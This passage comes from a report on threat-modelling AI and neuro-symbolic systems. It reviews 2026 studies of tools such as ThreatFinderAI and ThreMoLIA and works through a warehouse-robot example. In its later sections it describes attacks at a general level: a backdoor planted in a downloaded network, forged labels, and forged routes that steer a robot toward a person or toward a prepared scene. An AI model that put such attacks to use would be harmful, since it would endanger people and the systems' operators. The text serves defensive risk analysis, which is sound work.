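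Ikhsan and colleagues try to save analysts from starting again with every new application. Their library lists the general risks of each building block of a neuro-symbolic system. A developer draws the system from these blocks and obtains a general risk model. The organisation using the system then adds the system's purpose, the people affected and the possible harm.

A language model that sorts new terms into a hierarchy carries the general risk of inventing a false classification. In a hospital, the model might file a wrist bone under the forearm, and a patient could receive the wrong treatment. In an online shop, the same kind of mistake puts a product in the wrong category and loses sales.

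This division of labour would suit attack patterns, since the supplier of the warehouse robots knows the network and the warehouse operator knows who walks its aisles. But Ikhsan and colleagues illustrated the method with one component and an accidental error rather than an attack. They did not test whether analysts who use the library find more risks or work faster.

In a 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three threat-modelling methods, including ThreatFinderAI, on a company's system that uses language models to read customers' e-mails and write market reports. They compared the results with the nine categories of OWASP's 2025 top ten that applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI and one other method each covered four categories, and the third covered three. All three missed supply-chain risks, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaked system prompts and misinformation.

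Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question, but they had only read a report about the methods, not used them. The coverage figures come from a single system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which category.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a stricter test. They took two applications built with deliberate flaws, gave two tools a description and diagrams of each, and counted how many of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats the tools identified.

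| Tool | First application | Second application | AI flaws in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, based on a language model | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 10 of 10 |
| Microsoft's threat-modelling tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 0 of 10 |

ThreMoLIA uses AI-specific catalogues and Microsoft's tool does not, so the difference in their results on AI flaws supports adding such catalogues. The overall comparison favours ThreMoLIA, but the researchers developed that tool themselves. ThreMoLIA's count of 58 combines results from two sets of documents, and listing threats that match no flaw does not lower either tool's count. The language model, GPT-5, may have seen the applications during training, although the researchers renamed them.

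A language model alone may not be enough to adapt a catalogue to a new system. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on classifying threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE category. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Models adapted to security or telecommunications did not consistently outperform general ones.

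### Whether the list is complete

None of these results shows that a list of attacks is complete. Karagjaur's "completeness" score of 0.93 is the share of the thesis's seven system components that Mistral Small has (6.5 of 7, with half a point for training), so a threat model could score 1.00 and still omit most attacks. The 70 planted flaws are a better test, but a company analysing its own system has no such set of known flaws to check against.

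Comparing two analysts' lists is one possible substitute. In the second application, ThreMoLIA found 54 flaws with one set of documents and 52 with a larger set. If the combined figure of 58 counts every flaw found in either run, both runs found the same 48. A standard estimate of the total from two overlapping counts is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. A team that relied on this estimate would conclude it had missed almost nothing, but five more flaws existed. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but searches with the same tool probably overlook the same difficult flaws, and two analysts trained on the same catalogue may do so too.

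How well human analysts agree is even less clear. Adamov and colleagues warn that expert threat models contain omissions and disagreements. The closest evidence here is that only four of seven ThreatFinderAI users found all the relevant threats. None of these studies had several analysts adapt the same patterns independently and then measured how closely their lists agreed, and such a measurement may not exist for hybrid systems.

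Some disagreements would only be about names. One analyst might file the box in the aisle under the network's input and another under the planner's model. They would avoid this disagreement if both recorded where the attack enters and where it takes effect.

#### Parts missing from the diagram

An analyst who leaves a part out of the diagram will miss attacks on it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of their three methods had symbols for supply-chain elements such as third-party software libraries, which may explain why all three missed supply-chain risks.

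The warehouse diagram has the same gap. The analyst struck out changes to the weights during training because outsiders cannot reach the supplier's server. But if the supplier started from a network it had downloaded from a public website, whoever uploaded that network could have already put a backdoor in it, and the analyst was wrong to strike out the attack.

The diagram also omits a loop through the physical world. The planner's route determines where the robot goes and therefore what its camera photographs next. A visitor who forges a route can steer the robot towards a prepared scene, even though the planner sends no data to the network.

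#### Longer lists

The number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of modules, but the number of indirect routes can grow much faster. Each module adds 12 candidates, so ten modules have 120. If every module can send data to every other, a system of five modules has 16 routes from one given module to another that visit no module twice, and a system of ten has 109,601.

Real systems have far fewer connections than the maximum possible. The company system studied by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues has 19 elements and 27 data flows, compared with 342 possible one-way connections. An analyst can also limit the routes to examine by starting only from points that outsiders can reach and stopping where a component checks the data against an independent source. Someone still has to decide which long routes to ignore and, as with any other decision, write down the reason.

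#### Attacks that may not work

A completed template can describe an attack that fails. Forging the label "clear" ranks high on the warehouse list because the planner would then send a robot towards a person. If the robot also has a laser scanner that stops its motors in front of any obstacle, the forged label may cause only a delay. The pattern would still look right, since every field is filled in and the data flow is correct.

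The analyst can mark each pattern as untested, tested on a copy or tested on the real system, much as MITRE marks the maturity of its techniques. Testing a forged label in an empty aisle, with a dummy in the robot's path, would take an afternoon. A few failed attempts would not show that the attack never works. If an attack fails in 20 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), and a daily visitor can keep trying.
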